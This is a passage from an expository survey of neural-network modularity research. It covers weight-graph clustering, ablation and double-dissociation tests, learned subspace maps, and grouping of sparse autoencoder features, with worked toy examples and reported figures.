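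Filan and colleagues suspected that clusters form when parts of a network compute different things independently. To test this, they trained networks on images of two digits side by side. In one version the digits were the same, and the network had to name that digit. In the other the digits were independent, and the network had to give the last digit of their sum, so it would help to process each half separately before combining them. After pruning, the n-cut was 0.72 below that of shuffled networks when the digits were independent, but only 0.11 below when they matched. With pictures of clothing, the gaps were 0.41 and 0.35, and the network with matching halves had the lower n-cut. The task clearly has some influence on clustering, but even in the best case about 70 percent of the edge weight ran between groups.

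Another of their experiments makes it harder to interpret the groups as performing sub-tasks. They trained networks on images of random noise with random labels. After pruning, networks that failed to learn the labels were no more clusterable than their shuffles. Ten networks that memorized 3,000 of these images had an average n-cut of 8.75, against 9.15 for their shuffles, which is a larger gap than for networks trained on real digits without dropout. Random labels have no meaningful sub-tasks, so clusters can apparently form as a side effect of learning anything.

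The method gave weaker results on convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image. Small convolutional networks were mostly no more clusterable than their shuffles. Six large models trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, each had a lower n-cut than at least 99 of 100 shuffles, but the difference was often small. ResNet-50 scored 4.125, while its shuffles averaged 4.185. Inception-V3 had the lowest n-cut, probably because its designers built it from parallel branches, but it scored 2.91 and its shuffles 2.94.

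### The two-job network as a graph

The network with two jobs and two hidden units shows how this method can go wrong. Its hidden units are $h_1 = a_1 - b_1$ and $h_2 = a_2 - b_2$. Output A is $h_1 + 2h_2$, and output B is $-2h_1 - h_2$. In the network's graph, each input has an edge of weight 1 to its hidden unit. The edges from $h_1$ to A and from $h_2$ to B also have weight 1, and the other two edges have weight 2.

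To group by job, put $a_1$, $a_2$ and A on one side and $b_1$, $b_2$ and B on the other. The best place for $h_2$ is then with A, and the best place for $h_1$ is with B. Each group has volume 10, and edges with a total weight of 4 cross between them, so the n-cut is $4/10 + 4/10 = 0.8$. A different division does better:

$$\{a_1, b_1, h_1, B\} \quad \text{and} \quad \{a_2, b_2, h_2, A\}.$$

Only two edges, each of weight 1, cross between the groups, so the n-cut is $2/10 + 2/10 = 0.4$. This is the lowest possible score for two groups, so a perfect search would return groups that each mix both jobs. If the network had four hidden units, one for each input, the two jobs would share no edges and the split by job would score 0.

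Taking absolute values discards the signs that separate the two jobs. If all the weights were positive, so that $h_1 = a_1 + b_1$ and $h_2 = a_2 + b_2$, the graph and its scores would be identical. But $a_1$ and $b_1$ would then have the same effect on the network's outputs, and it would get both jobs wrong. In the original network, the $b$ inputs can only lower output A, and ReLU removes this effect when job A is inactive.

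Keeping the signs of the weights doesn't necessarily help. *No Clustering, No Routing* (2025) studies how transformers, the architecture behind most language models, process rare tokens. It includes a signed score that is higher when connections are positive within groups and negative between them. In the two-job network, splitting by job gives a score of 0.5 if both hidden units are grouped with A and −0.5 if both are grouped with B. Reversing the sign of every weight swaps these two scores but leaves all outputs unchanged, because the hidden units are linear and the two reversals cancel.

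Rescaling the weights can also change the n-cut without changing the function the network computes. For example, multiplying the weights into both hidden units by 10 and dividing the weights out of them by 10 lowers the n-cut of the mixed division from 0.4 to about 0.01. When Filan and colleagues train networks for a low n-cut, they rescale the weights so that training cannot lower it this way.

### Grouping neurons by activity or by effect

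Neurons can also form groups because they do similar things, whatever their wiring. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, compared two ways of defining similarity in 249 small digit classifiers. Upstream measures compare what drives two neurons, for example whether their activations rise and fall together. Downstream measures compare what the neurons affect, for example whether they push the outputs in similar ways. For each measure, Lange and colleagues searched for the groups with the highest modularity score:

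$$Q = \sum_g \left(e_g - s_g^2\right).$$

Here $e_g$ is the share of all similarity that is between neurons in group $g$, and $s_g$ is the share that involves the group's neurons, counting each pair once for each of its two neurons. $s_g^2$ is the value of $e_g$ expected by chance.

The upstream measures mostly agreed with one another about which neurons belong together, and so did the downstream measures, but the two families agreed little with each other. Lange and colleagues found the same disagreement in untrained networks, and training slightly reduced it, so superposition isn't needed to explain it. Shared neurons could also cause such a disagreement. In the toy network that computes absolute values, for example, one neuron responds to one feature, but deleting it damages only the output for another.

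Dropout raised $Q$ more than any other method they tried, although they had expected it to lower modularity by spreading each function over many neurons. $Q$ rose because groups of neurons became near-copies of one another, which they note has little to do with the usual idea of a module. This copying may explain why dropout lowered the n-cuts that Filan and colleagues measured. Dropout may also, or instead, have lowered them by reducing superposition, since Bereska and colleagues found fewer effective features with dropout.

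### Networks with known parts

Digit classifiers may have no separate parts to find. Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023), in *Neural Sculpting*, therefore trained networks on logical functions whose parts they knew. In the simplest function, two outputs depend only on the first two inputs, and the other two only on the last two. To measure how strongly an input connects to an output, they multiplied the absolute weights along each path between them and added up the products.

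In networks with one hidden layer, connections within each part were significantly stronger than connections between parts. In networks with two or three hidden layers, the test failed to separate the parts at any width. These deeper networks had at least 24 neurons in each hidden layer for only four binary inputs and gave the correct answer in every case, so a shortage of neurons can hardly be the reason. Standard training does little to remove connections whose effects cancel out, and taking absolute values of the weights counts those connections at full strength.

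Patil and colleagues next pruned neurons, then edges, retraining after each step and stopping when accuracy fell. The remaining connections matched the known parts. They also trained networks to classify two digits with separate outputs for each digit. After pruning, 33 of 36 networks split into two completely separate modules. In a harder task that combined two digits through three logical functions, the method usually found the three output modules but often put all the middle-layer neurons into one group.

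The modularity score is uninformative when all neurons form one group, because then $e_g = s_g = 1$ and $Q = 0$ whether the layer is a single tightly connected module or has no structure. Patil and colleagues used a version based on distances between neurons, which also fails when every neuron is a separate module, so they added a statistical test to handle both cases. The n-cut can make a network look modular just because a few tiny fragments are disconnected from the rest. If eleven pairs of neurons are cut off from an otherwise undivided network, the pairs and the remainder make 12 groups with an n-cut of 0. Filan and colleagues sometimes found near-zero scores for this reason and retrained those networks.

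### Clusters in transformers

More recent studies apply these methods to transformers. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, clustered the neurons of DeiT-III, a transformer that classifies images. Before pruning, the network's n-cut was 0.27 below that of copies with shuffled weights. The gap grew to 0.54 when 70 percent of the weights were pruned and to 1.03 at 90 percent. Much of this growth came from the positions of the deleted weights. When the shuffles kept those positions fixed, the gap at 70 percent was only 0.33.

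Zhang also tested whether the model's functions had become more separate. For each of 100 image classes, an optimization procedure found a small circuit of nodes that reproduced the model's decisions about that class. These circuits seem to capture what each class depends on. In a model pruned without retraining, restoring the deleted weights inside a class's circuit undid 93 percent of the damage to that class, while restoring as many weights elsewhere undid at most 42 percent. The circuits contained 15.0 percent of the nodes in the original model and 15.8 percent in pruned models retrained on labelled images, and those in the retrained models overlapped at least as much as those in the original. A lower n-cut therefore didn't mean more separate functions, which agrees with the finding in *Dynamics of specialization* that modular wiring need not produce modular function.

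Clustering attention heads has given a more encouraging result. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, scored how well the directions one head writes to line up with the directions another head reads from. Rotating a head's internal coordinates doesn't change this score, so such a rotation can't hide a connection. Clustering the 144 heads of GPT-2 small produced five communities. One community of 30 heads contained all five heads already known to copy repeated text.

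Wang replaced the outputs of these 30 heads with their averages. This removed 94.7 percent of the model's ability to predict repeated random tokens, compared with a median of 1.9 percent for matched random sets of heads. Replacing only the five known heads removed 60.8 percent, so the clustering had found relevant heads that the usual test missed. But Wang tested only this community, because its function was already known, so the result is half of a double dissociation. The community also contained two of the three heads known for a different task, completing sentences with the right name.

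Heads are also much larger units than neurons. Wang found 140,927 pairs of neurons with an alignment of at least 0.2, when 14 would be expected by chance. But most of the 620 million pairs were no more aligned than chance, and the strong connections alone do not show that neurons form modules. Golechha and colleagues, who also used spectral clustering, describe the clusters in pretrained models as highly enmeshed.

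Other studies group neurons by the tasks they support. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 46 tasks from four cognitive domains and found that tasks from the same domain share more neurons than tasks from different domains, even after controlling for similar wording. This doesn't establish that the domains have separate neurons. *Pre-carved Niches* (2026) followed such divisions through early training and concluded that input statistics and architecture largely shape them before learning begins, and that training then amplifies them. The results also depend on the method used. In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (2025), pruning whole blocks gave the parts of a model more clearly defined roles than other pruning strategies did.

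### Separating superposition from other causes

A plain rotation can produce the same poor scores as superposition. Consider a version of the two-job network with four linear hidden units, enough for all four features, in which 45-degree rotations mix $a_1$ with $b_1$ and $a_2$ with $b_2$. With suitable output weights, this network has no superposition and is correct on every input. Yet grouping by job again scores 0.8 at best, and the division that mixes the jobs again scores 0.4, so an n-cut can't distinguish this network from the one with superposition.

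Poor clustering can also mean that the task has no separate parts, or that the network kept connections it didn't need. Patil and colleagues' results on logical functions rule out the first explanation for their networks and support the second. None of these studies measured how many features its networks stored per dimension, so their results don't show how much superposition contributed to poor clustering.

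Training a wider network on the same jobs would help here, but only if researchers also prune each network as far as its accuracy allows, because unneeded connections can hide the split between jobs even in a wide network. The networks would also have to reach similar accuracy, since a narrow network might separate its jobs by dropping some features.

Another approach keeps the network fixed and uses features instead of neurons as the nodes of the graph. Longon and Klindt (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, made a similar substitution in scores that measure how alike two networks are. Two networks that store the same features in different mixtures of neurons can look less alike than they are. In toy models, replacing the neurons with the entries of a sparse autoencoder usually raised the scores. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations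 in Superposition* (2026) derives the size of this distortion for several common measures and traces it to the overlaps between feature directions.

For clustering, the experiment would also need a comparison with the best rotation of the original axes. If rotating the axes is enough to separate the jobs, superposition didn't hide them. If the jobs separate only in a larger set of overlapping directions, superposition probably did hide them.

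Even with the correct features, the graph must leave out interference weights. Suppose we connect the two-job network's inputs directly to its outputs and weight each edge by the absolute value of the total connection. The split by job then scores 1.0, and the split that mixes the jobs scores 0.67. Dropping the negative connections, which never change an output when only one job is active, lowers the score for the split by job to 0.

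## Ablation tests of neurons and of subspaces

To find out which parts of a network matter for which tasks, researchers disable a part and measure which abilities get worse. This method, called ablation, tests for modules more directly than clustering the weights does, because a connection can be strong and still make no difference to what the network does.

To ablate a neuron, researchers have to replace its activation with another number, because the next layer still needs an input. If the activation is always close to 5, replacing it with zero is a large change to a value the next layer doesn't normally receive, and the resulting damage may have nothing to do with the neuron's function. Researchers therefore often use the neuron's average activation, or its activation on a slightly different input.

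*A Neural Model for Word Repetition* (2025) describes a network that repeats words aloud. Deleting its hidden units one at a time impaired the repetition of invented words slightly more than that of real ones, and no deletion clearly did the reverse. This is only half of a double dissociation, so invented words may just be harder for the network. Even a full double dissociation wouldn't prove that a network has modules. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) cites Plaut and Shallice, who produced one in 1993 by damaging a small network that had no separate modules. The evidence for modules therefore also depends on how much each ablation harms the task it should spare, and on whether a random ablation of the same size does similar harm.

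### Deleting neurons

Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024), in *Modularity in Transformers*, looked for neurons in the language model Mistral 7B that were especially active on one kind of text. They deleted these neurons until the model had lost about a fifth of its accuracy at predicting that kind of text. On average, they had to delete 3.4 percent of the neurons they studied.

Some subjects separated well. Deleting the biology neurons reduced accuracy on biology to 78 percent of its original level but left accuracy on code from GitHub at 99 percent. Deleting the GitHub neurons reduced accuracy on the code to 79 percent and did not affect accuracy on biology. Related subjects separated less well. Deleting the neurons for medical abstracts reduced accuracy on those abstracts to 80 percent and accuracy on professional medicine exam questions to 62 percent.

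Testing deletions in both directions matters for each pair of text types. For example, deleting the neurons for philosophy papers reduced accuracy on the proceedings of the European Parliament to 44 percent, compared with 78 percent on philosophy. Deleting the neurons for the proceedings barely affected accuracy on philosophy. A researcher who had tried only the first deletion might have concluded that the two kinds of text share a module.

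Since the model kept four fifths of each ability, these deletions may have removed only its most specialized neurons. In an image classifier, selectivity fell considerably when Pochinkov and colleagues deleted enough neurons to remove 80 percent of the accuracy on a class instead of 50 percent. They suspect that the attention layers, which they left intact, caused the drop. It may also have happened because the deletions had begun to remove neurons that several classes share. Pochinkov and colleagues also found that the overlaps between groups of selected neurons followed a similar pattern in untrained models, so part of the pattern comes from similarities between the inputs.

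In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) trained a network with 58 million parameters on ten ways of editing a string of symbols, such as copying or reversing it. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of neuron activations that could perform it with all the others fixed at their averages. To check the method, they applied it to small networks compiled from programs for four of the tasks, and it recovered every neuron in the known circuits.

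Most pairs of circuits in the trained network had an overlap of 0.20 to 0.30, measured as the number of neurons they share divided by the number in either circuit. This doesn't necessarily mean that the tasks share computation, because two random selections the size of the largest circuit, which kept 39 percent of the activations, would have an overlap of about 0.24. The circuits for reversing a string, swapping its ends and shifting it had higher overlaps, from 0.36 to 0.42, but this didn't make them interchangeable. The swap circuit reversed only 27 percent of strings correctly.

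Combining circuits also gave mixed results. Together, the circuits for repeating and reversing a string could repeat its last symbol with 78 percent accuracy, a task neither could do alone. But combining the swap and reverse circuits reduced accuracy on reversing from 96 to 45 percent. If the circuits were independent modules, adding the swap circuit should not have made reversing less accurate. Some of the drop may have occurred because Mondorf and colleagues took the averages for the remaining neurons from only one of the two tasks.

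These experiments show that a circuit is enough to perform a task, whereas a double dissociation requires that removing the circuit harms the task. Mondorf and colleagues don't guarantee that their circuits contain every neuron involved. They also found notably different circuits when they replaced neurons' activations with zeros instead of averages.

### Four kinds of reasoning in large models

The best evidence for modules made of neurons comes from *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (August 2026), which describes ablations in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The 46 tasks tested language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each problem had a nearly identical counterpart with a different answer, such as 86 + 16 for 86 + 15. A neuron ranked highly if its activation differed between the two versions and the answer was sensitive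 to that difference.

The researchers took the top 0.1 percent of neurons for one task and ablated them while the model did another task, giving each neuron the value it had on the alternative version of the problem. If both tasks belonged to the same domain, accuracy fell by 25.9 percent on average. If they belonged to different domains, it fell by 2.5 percent. The results by domain were:

| Domain of the ablated neurons | Drop on other tasks in the domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
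|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | less than 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Replacing the neurons' activations with averages or zeros gave similar results. The domains mostly use the same middle and late layers, so depth alone doesn't explain their separation. Ablating language neurons caused models to make grammatical errors but largely preserved their ability to reason.

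This counts against the view that language models have no boundaries between neurons. But the sets of neurons aren't disjoint. Their overlap, measured as in *Circuit Compositions*, averages 12.9 percent within a domain and 3.0 percent between domains. For sets of equal size, an overlap of 3.0 percent means that each set shares about 6 percent of its neurons with the other. Random sets of this size would overlap by only about 0.05 percent.

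The selection also favors neurons that distinguish the tasks. A neuron that helps the model read any addition problem may be equally active on 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, so it may rank low even if the model depends on it heavily. Most of the computation that tasks share could lie among the other 99.9 percent of neurons, which these ablations leave intact.

*Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) reports a less clear separation between functions within language. It compares lesions resembling brain damage in OLMo, an ordinary language model, and OLMoE, which passes each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. In both models, deleting up to 2 percent of the units, chosen for their association with a particular language disorder, did more harm than deleting units at random. But the functions were more dispersed and overlapped more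 in OLMo than in OLMoE.

### Looking for jobs in other coordinates

Neurons are only one way to divide a layer, and Saha and colleagues tested three. They multiply a layer's activations $h$ by a square matrix $Q$ and divide the resulting coordinates into three groups:

$$Qh = (z_A,\ z_B,\ z_{\text{rest}}).$$

One group is for job A, one is for job B, and the remainder keeps everything else. To ablate job A, they set $z_A$ to zero and use the inverse of $Q$ to return to the original coordinates. Depending on which matrices they allow, this tests for modularity at three levels:

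- **Neurons.** $Q$ only changes the order of the coordinates, so each neuron belongs entirely to one group.
- **Rotation.** $Q$ may rotate the space, which lets a group consist of any set of perpendicular directions.
- **Linear map.** $Q$ may be any invertible matrix with a bounded condition number, the ratio between the most and the least it stretches any direction. The groups no longer have to be perpendicular.

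The levels are nested because reordering the coordinates is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection, and a rotation is an invertible map with a condition number of 1. The condition number is bounded because a map that stretches some directions far more than others could separate two jobs by amplifying tiny differences.

The original two-unit network needs the third level because the coordinates that separate its jobs aren't perpendicular. The matrix that produces these coordinates stretches one direction by a factor of 3 and leaves the length of another unchanged, so its condition number is only 3.

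The best way to learn $Q$ depends on the network. For networks with explicit tasks, Saha and colleagues train two linear readouts along with $Q$. One must do task A from $z_A$ alone, and the other must do task B from $z_B$ alone. They build the constraint into $Q$ because an unconstrained search would not return a valid reordering or rotation. For a reordering, they start with a table that assigns each neuron partly to several positions, then round it to a one-to-one assignment. For a rotation, they adjust parameters that a fixed formula always converts into a rotation. For the linear map, they start from the learned rotation and penalize a high condition number.

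This training rewards each group for containing enough information to do its own task but doesn't directly penalize it for containing information about the other task, so the ablations test something the training doesn't directly optimize. But they aren't entirely independent of the training, because Saha and colleagues save the version of $Q$ whose ablations have the largest selective effects so far.

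### The dissociation index

To score the ablations, let $s_A$ be the loss of accuracy on task A when they remove $z_A$, and let $c_A$ be the loss on task A when they remove $z_B$ instead. With the same definitions for task B, the double dissociation index is

$$\mathrm{DDI} = \max\big(\min(s_A, s_B) - \max(c_A, c_B),\ 0\big).$$

The index compares the weaker of the two intended effects with the larger of the two side effects. It is zero if either side effect is as large as the weaker intended effect.

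One of their experiments used a standard task from neuroscience. A network sees moving colored dots and must report either their direction or their color, depending on a cue. The average accuracies across ten networks were:

| Ablation | Motion | Color |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion subspace | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Color subspace | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Everything else | 72.4% | 72.0% |

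The intended effects average 36.4 and 31.4 points and the side effects 3.6 and 2.6, which gives an index of $0.314 - 0.036 = 0.278$. A perfect dissociation would score only about 0.37, because the network would be right half the time by guessing. Only the general linear map separated motion from color, while dividing the network by neurons or by a rotation gave an index near zero, however many dimensions the groups had.

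Both jobs also depend on the rest of the network. Removing the remaining dimensions (last row) lowers performance on each by about 15 points, which suggests that the two jobs share some of what they need.

### Tanh networks without specialized neurons

In a larger experiment, Saha and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which process an input step by step and feed each step's activations into the next. Each network had 256 units and learned 11 tasks with more than 95 percent accuracy. Some used softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, and others used tanh, which keeps activations between −1 and 1. Earlier research had found groups of specialized neurons in softplus networks but not in tanh networks.

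The main comparison was between two tasks with no obvious computation in common. In one, the network reports the direction opposite to a stimulus. In the other, it reports which of two stimuli is stronger. Saha and colleagues counted a neuron as specialized if its activity varied more than three times as much on one task as on the other. By that standard, 74 percent of softplus neurons were specialized, but only 30 percent of tanh neurons. The ablations gave these scores:

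| Division | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

A learned assignment of neurons raised the tanh networks' score only to 0.08. An answer counts as correct if it is within 36 degrees of the right direction, so a network guessing at random would be right about 20 percent of the time. If ablation reduces the network to guessing, a perfect dissociation would score about 0.75 to 0.8. By that standard, the softplus networks separate the tasks almost completely, and the linear map reaches more than half of the perfect score in the tanh networks.

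The tanh result shows that a network can have modules even when its neurons are unspecialized. But it doesn't show that superposition had hidden the modules, because most of the improvement came from a rotation, and rotated features can make every neuron polysemantic without any superposition. Saha and colleagues didn't measure how many features their networks stored per dimension, and they treat superposition and modularity as separate questions.

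Two further pairs of tasks shared computation. One added a delay between the stimuli to the comparison task, and the other added a second set of stimuli for the network to ignore. Even with the best settings for the linear map, the index never rose above 0.052 in softplus networks or 0.002 in tanh networks. Softplus networks, whose neurons had separated the unrelated tasks, also failed to separate the tasks in these pairs, so shared computation is a more likely explanation than hidden boundaries. Removing single features or pieces of the weights could still separate the tasks, but Saha and colleagues didn't test that.

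The low scores also show that a flexible map doesn't automatically find two modules. In the motion and color networks, random maps with the same amounts of stretching scored 0.0009 on average. When Saha and colleagues shuffled the correct answers before learning the map, it scored 0.010, compared with 0.261 when they used the real answers in the same set of tests.

### Content and style, syntax and meaning

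Large pretrained models aren't trained on two separate tasks, so Saha and colleagues learned $Q$ from pairs of examples. For image models, they repainted photographs in the styles of different paintings. Training moved pictures of the same scene closer together in the content subspace and pictures in the same style closer together in the style subspace. For language models, they paired sentences with the same meaning and sentences with the same grammatical structure.

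They tested the image models on 100 scenes in 100 styles. For each picture they found the 99 nearest others in the style subspace and counted how many shared its style. They then did the same in the content subspace and divided the first average by the second. A ratio of 1 means that the style subspace holds no more information about style than the content subspace does, by this measure. They calculated a corresponding ratio for content. In Swin-Base, an image transformer, the results were:

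| Division | Style ratio | Content ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1.10 | 1.02 |
| Rotation | 7.23 | 2.56 |
| Linear map | 16.08 | 5.26 |

Most other image models showed the same progression. ResNets were the main exception, with ratios close to 1 even for the linear map. Some maps had condition numbers around 10,000, so they relied on stretching some directions far more than others, though Saha and colleagues also found good separation at much lower condition numbers.

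For language models, the score is the share of a subspace's correct retrievals that the other subspace fails to match. In GPT-2 XL, dividing the neurons gave a score of 0 for both syntax and meaning when only the nearest sentence counted. A rotation scored 0.85 for syntax and 0.48 for meaning, and the linear map scored 0.95 and 0.79.

According to the abstract, these properties "dissociate under subspace ablation", but the methods section describes only retrieval for vision and language models. Nobody removed the syntax subspace and checked whether a model could still process meaning. Saha and colleagues call this kind of behavioral test a natural next step in their discussion.

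In their motion and color networks, a standard regression method found one direction that predicted the strength of the motion well and another that did the same for color. Removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so the network contained the information but didn't depend on it in that form. The same could be true of the syntax and meaning subspaces. They also come from activations averaged over all the tokens in a sentence, and the language model itself never uses those averages.

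The retrieval results show that neurons can overlap even when the information they carry is well separated. As a check, Saha and colleagues tried to separate the content of digit pictures from the identity of the digit. This is impossible because the content determines the digit, and the method correctly failed.

### More jobs than the space has room for

An invertible map changes the coordinates of a space without adding any. If $K$ jobs need subspaces of $d_1, \dots, d_K$ dimensions and no two may share any, a layer with $D$ dimensions can separate them all only if

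$$d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_K \leq D .$$

The modified two-job network fails this test because its jobs need two dimensions each and it has only two in total. The trained toy network with two linked sets of ten features in ten dimensions also fails.

Most pairs of jobs in a large network will easily fit into separate subspaces. In the motion and color networks, the index stopped improving at about 15 to 20 dimensions per subspace, so the two jobs needed at most 40 of the 256 dimensions. But at 15 dimensions each, no more than 17 jobs could have separate subspaces.

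Success with every pair doesn't guarantee success with all the jobs together. Take three features in a plane, with directions $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ of length 1 at 120 degrees to one another. Each job returns one feature, by computing $\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot h)$, and only one feature is active at a time. To separate jobs 1 and 2, use the coordinates

$$u = w_1 \cdot h, \qquad v = w_2 \cdot h .$$

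Setting $u$ to zero destroys job 1 and leaves job 2 unchanged, and setting $v$ to zero does the reverse. This is a perfect double dissociation, and by symmetry every other pair of jobs passes the same test. But the three directions add up to zero, so $w_3 \cdot h = -(u + v)$. When only feature 3 is active, with value $x$, both $u$ and $v$ equal $-x/2$. Setting $u$ to zero then halves the output of job 3, and setting both $u$ and $v$ to zero destroys it.

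The dissociation index would not detect this damage because it includes only the two jobs that the map is meant to separate. A stricter test would be to learn the map for one pair of jobs and then measure how well the network does every other job. The networks with 11 tasks would suit this test well, but Saha and colleagues leave divisions into more than two functions as an open question. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) describes a method for finding many subspaces without labels. This method also has to divide a fixed number of dimensions among the subspaces, and according to the paper, the current version may not be good enough to trace circuits between them.

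The limit is severe in the networks that Linsefors and Bushnaq designed. In the earlier example, a layer of width 10,000 holds about 40,000 small networks of width 10 but has room for only 1,000 separate 10-dimensional subspaces. Changing the coordinates lets modules lie in more directions without increasing the number that can be completely separate.

An engineer may not need complete separation. If the small networks occupy random subspaces, projecting out one network's subspace removes on average only 0.1 percent of the squared length of a direction that another network uses. Projecting out 100 subspaces removes about 10 percent, and projecting out 1,000 erases the entire layer. Removing subspaces in these networks, like deleting neurons, can therefore isolate a narrow job but not a broad one.

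## Grouping recovered features into modules

When jobs need more dimensions than a layer has, a list of the layer's features could still separate the jobs, as it does in the modified two-job network. Many researchers therefore first estimate a network's features, then look for groups among those features instead of among neurons.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

The most common tool for the first step is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). It turns a layer's activation vector $h$ into a longer list $z$, then tries to rebuild $h$ from that list:

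$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

Each number in $z$ is the activation of one dictionary entry, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, usually of length 1, is that entry's direction. Training minimizes the average of

$$\|h-\hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j .$$

The first term penalizes errors in the copy. The second penalizes activity in the dictionary, so only a few entries are active on any one input. If the network's own features are sparse and add up linearly, the description with the lowest total penalty should use their true directions. Some newer versions drop the second term and keep only the $k$ largest activations.

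An SAE describes what a layer contains but not how the network computes it. A transcoder has the same kind of dictionary, but it is trained to predict the output of a layer of neurons from that layer's input. Each entry reads from one direction in the input and writes to one in the output, so it can replace part of the computation.

Rebuilding $h$ exactly in the original two-job network takes only four entries. Their directions are $(1,0)$ for $a_1$, $(0,1)$ for $a_2$, $(-1,0)$ for $b_1$ and $(0,-1)$ for $b_2$. Their activations, in the same order, are $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_2)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h_1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h_2)$.

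To group them, we can measure how often two entries are active together with the phi coefficient:

$$\varphi_{ij} = \frac{p_{ij} - p_i\,p_j}{\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)\,p_j(1-p_j)}} .$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of inputs on which entry $i$ is active, and $p_{ij}$ is the share on which $i$ and $j$ are both active. Suppose each job comes up independently on one input in a hundred, and its two features are then each active half the time, independently of each other. For two features of the same job, $p_i = 0.005$ and $p_{ij} = 0.0025$, so $\varphi$ is about 0.5. For features of different jobs, $\varphi$ is about zero. Grouping by $\varphi$ therefore puts $a_1$ with $a_2$ and $b_1$ with $b_2$.

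Deleting one group of entries removes that group's job and can correct the output of the other job. When $a_1 = 0.8$ and $b_2 = 0.5$, both of the network's outputs are wrongly 0. Deleting job A's entries leaves $h = (0, -0.5)$, and output B is then 0.5, which is correct. The method has limits even in this example, because the two features partly cancel when $a_1 = 0.8$ and $b_1 = 0.5$, and the dictionary then shows only a weak $a_1$.

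### Features that are active together

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, grouped the features of Gemma-2-2B in this way. They ran 50,000 documents through an SAE with about 16,000 features, trained on one of the model's middle layers. They counted two features as active together if both fired within the same block of 256 tokens, then applied spectral clustering to the phi coefficients. With two groups, one fired mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English group split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for long scientific papers.

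The clustering used no information about the entries' directions, yet entries in the same group tended to point in similar directions. To test this, Li and colleagues also clustered the entries by direction. Agreement between the two sets of clusters was 954 standard deviations higher than with shuffled labels. They also trained a classifier to predict an entry's group from its direction, and it beat a classifier given random directions by 74 standard deviations.

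These figures rule out chance, but they don't measure how well the groups separate. With 16,000 entries, even a weak tendency would be many standard deviations from chance. Three groups would average more than 5,000 entries each in a 2,304-dimensional layer, so each group could easily span the whole layer. Li and colleagues didn't delete a group to see which abilities got worse. Code documents contain code tokens throughout, so entries for those tokens would fire in the same blocks even if the model processed each one separately. Running the same analysis on an untrained model would show how much of the grouping comes from the text alone.

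The groups also depend on what counts as similar. Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026), in *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, compared SAE entries in GPT-2 small by the networks of words that surround their strong activations. This recovered families such as punctuation and code templates, which clustering by direction missed. A group may also be a single feature that the SAE has cut into pieces. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) discusses the possibility that many entries each cover a small part of one continuous quantity, much as different cells in the hippocampus fire at different places in a room.

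In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) grouped SAE features and tested what the groups do. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts about topics such as the capital of China, and connected features in neighboring layers if the features' activations across the prompt's tokens correlated above 0.9. They dropped features that fire on more than 1 percent of ordinary text and treated each connected set of the remaining features as a candidate module.

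This rule links entries very easily. An entry that fires only on the word "China" correlates perfectly with any other entry that fires only there, whatever the two represent. The stronger evidence comes from editing the model. Deleting the China group and amplifying the Nigeria group should make the model name Abuja as China's capital. Deleting the group for capitals and amplifying the one for languages should make it answer "Chinese". With newly worded prompts, the edits produced the intended answer this often:

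| Edit | Country facts | Word translation | Verb changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the concept | 96% | 75% | 48% |
| Replace the relation | 93% | 98% | 23% |
| Replace both | 90% | 64% | 19% |

The method works well for countries but poorly for verbs, where replacing the relation never produced the intended synonym, antonym or past tense. Deng and colleagues report that deleting a group often preserves performance in other contexts, as it should if the group is a module. But each group covers only a single country or relation, so the results don't show that broad abilities such as arithmetic or French also have separate modules.

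Broader tasks may share more features. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) reports that 3 to 5 percent of SAE entries respond selectively to spatial information, and that different kinds of spatial task share 12 to 18 percent of their entries. If the sets come from the same dictionary, random sets of that size would share at most about 5 percent, so the overlap is limited but larger than chance.

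### False connections between features

Entries that are active together may still have nothing to do with each other's computation. To find circuits, researchers would like to connect features through the network's weights. Suppose one feature writes along the direction $d_i$ and a later feature reads along the direction $r_j$. The strength of the direct connection between them is

$$V_{ji} = r_j \cdot d_i ,$$

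which researchers call a virtual weight because it doesn't appear as a separate number in the network. Overlaps between unrelated directions produce false connections, the interference weights seen earlier in the two-job network, and these remain even when the researcher has found every feature correctly.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) demonstrated this in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note they call very preliminary. They returned to the storage model, in which each feature should affect only its own output, and trained it with 100 features in 20 dimensions. The model should have 100 real connections, but multiplying its weights together also gives up to 9,900 false ones. If the feature directions have length 1, the average squared overlap between them is at least 0.04, so a typical false connection is about a fifth as strong as a real one.

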